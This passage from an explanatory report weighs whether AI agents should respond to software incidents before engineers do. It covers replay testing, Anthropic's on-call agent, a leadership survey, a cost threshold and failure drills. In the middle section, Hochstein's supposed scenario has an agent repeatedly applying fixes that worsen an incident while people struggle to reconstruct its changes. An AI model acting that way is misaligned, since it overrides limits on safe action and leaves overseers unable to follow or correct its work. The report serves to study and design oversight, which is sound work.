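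Returning to shadow mode after every update could take months. SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026) describes a faster way to test an AI system that investigates software failures. Its developers record live investigations and replay them with each new model version. The chain could replay last year's 10,000 proposed starts overnight, then run a short shadow test for anything the old data doesn't cover. The chain also needs enough staff to do the work by hand after a withdrawal. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the fallback should last while developers fix the system.

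### Should an AI agent answer the alert first?

In software operations, two engineers disagreed in August 2026 about how much of the response to alerts AI should handle. Many software companies keep an engineer on call. Tane argues that this made sense only while people alone could investigate failures, and that alert thresholds exist to ration engineers' attention. An AI agent can read every weak signal, so a company could monitor far more closely and let the agent respond first. The agent would fix what it could and call an engineer only when stuck, with the evidence ready. Many fixes would arrive as a pull request, a proposed code change that a person accepts or rejects. Tane is building a company on this idea.

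Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for the system that tests and releases the company's code. Anthropic's AI model posts a first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its fixes are pull requests that the engineer on call reviews. A separate agent gradually turns on new features and can scale them back if it detects problems. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no figure for how often the analyses are right.

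Hochstein (2026), replying the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will fix many failures but worries about complex incidents in which an agent doesn't detect that it is stuck. The agent tries a fix, makes things worse and tries again. When people join, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes. Hochstein adds that agents can behave in ways no colleague would, and expects more capable agents to be harder to predict.

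Few companies seem ready for such an incident. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders. None of the 19 with agents in live use let them take high-risk actions without a person involved. But only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI, and eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done.

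The two agree about most incidents, so an agent's success rate won't settle the argument. What matters is how often a failed fix makes things worse, and by how much. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year, and an agent that responds first fixes 900 of them and saves $200 on each. That is an average saving of $180 per incident. If w is the share of incidents that the agent makes worse and W is the extra cost of each, letting it go first pays when

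w × W < $180

If a worsened incident costs an extra $500,000, the agent can be allowed to worsen at most about one incident in 2,800. By the earlier formula, proving that it meets this limit would take about 8,300 incidents without such a failure, or more than eight years. If the company can limit the damage to $5,000, 82 incidents without a failure are enough, which takes about a month. Tane's case is therefore strongest for actions the company can reverse in seconds, such as turning off a new feature, while Hochstein's is strongest for changes to a live database.

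A company can test Hochstein's scenario in a copy of its system. Engineers introduce faults that the agent can't fix. In half of the drills people respond from the start, and in the other half they join only after the agent has tried and failed. If recovery takes about as long either way, the agent can go first for that type of action. If it takes much longer after a failed fix, the agent should only diagnose. Engineers can introduce only the faults they have thought of, so after one failed fix, even an agent that passed the test should have to undo its change and call a person, and it should lose its permission to act.
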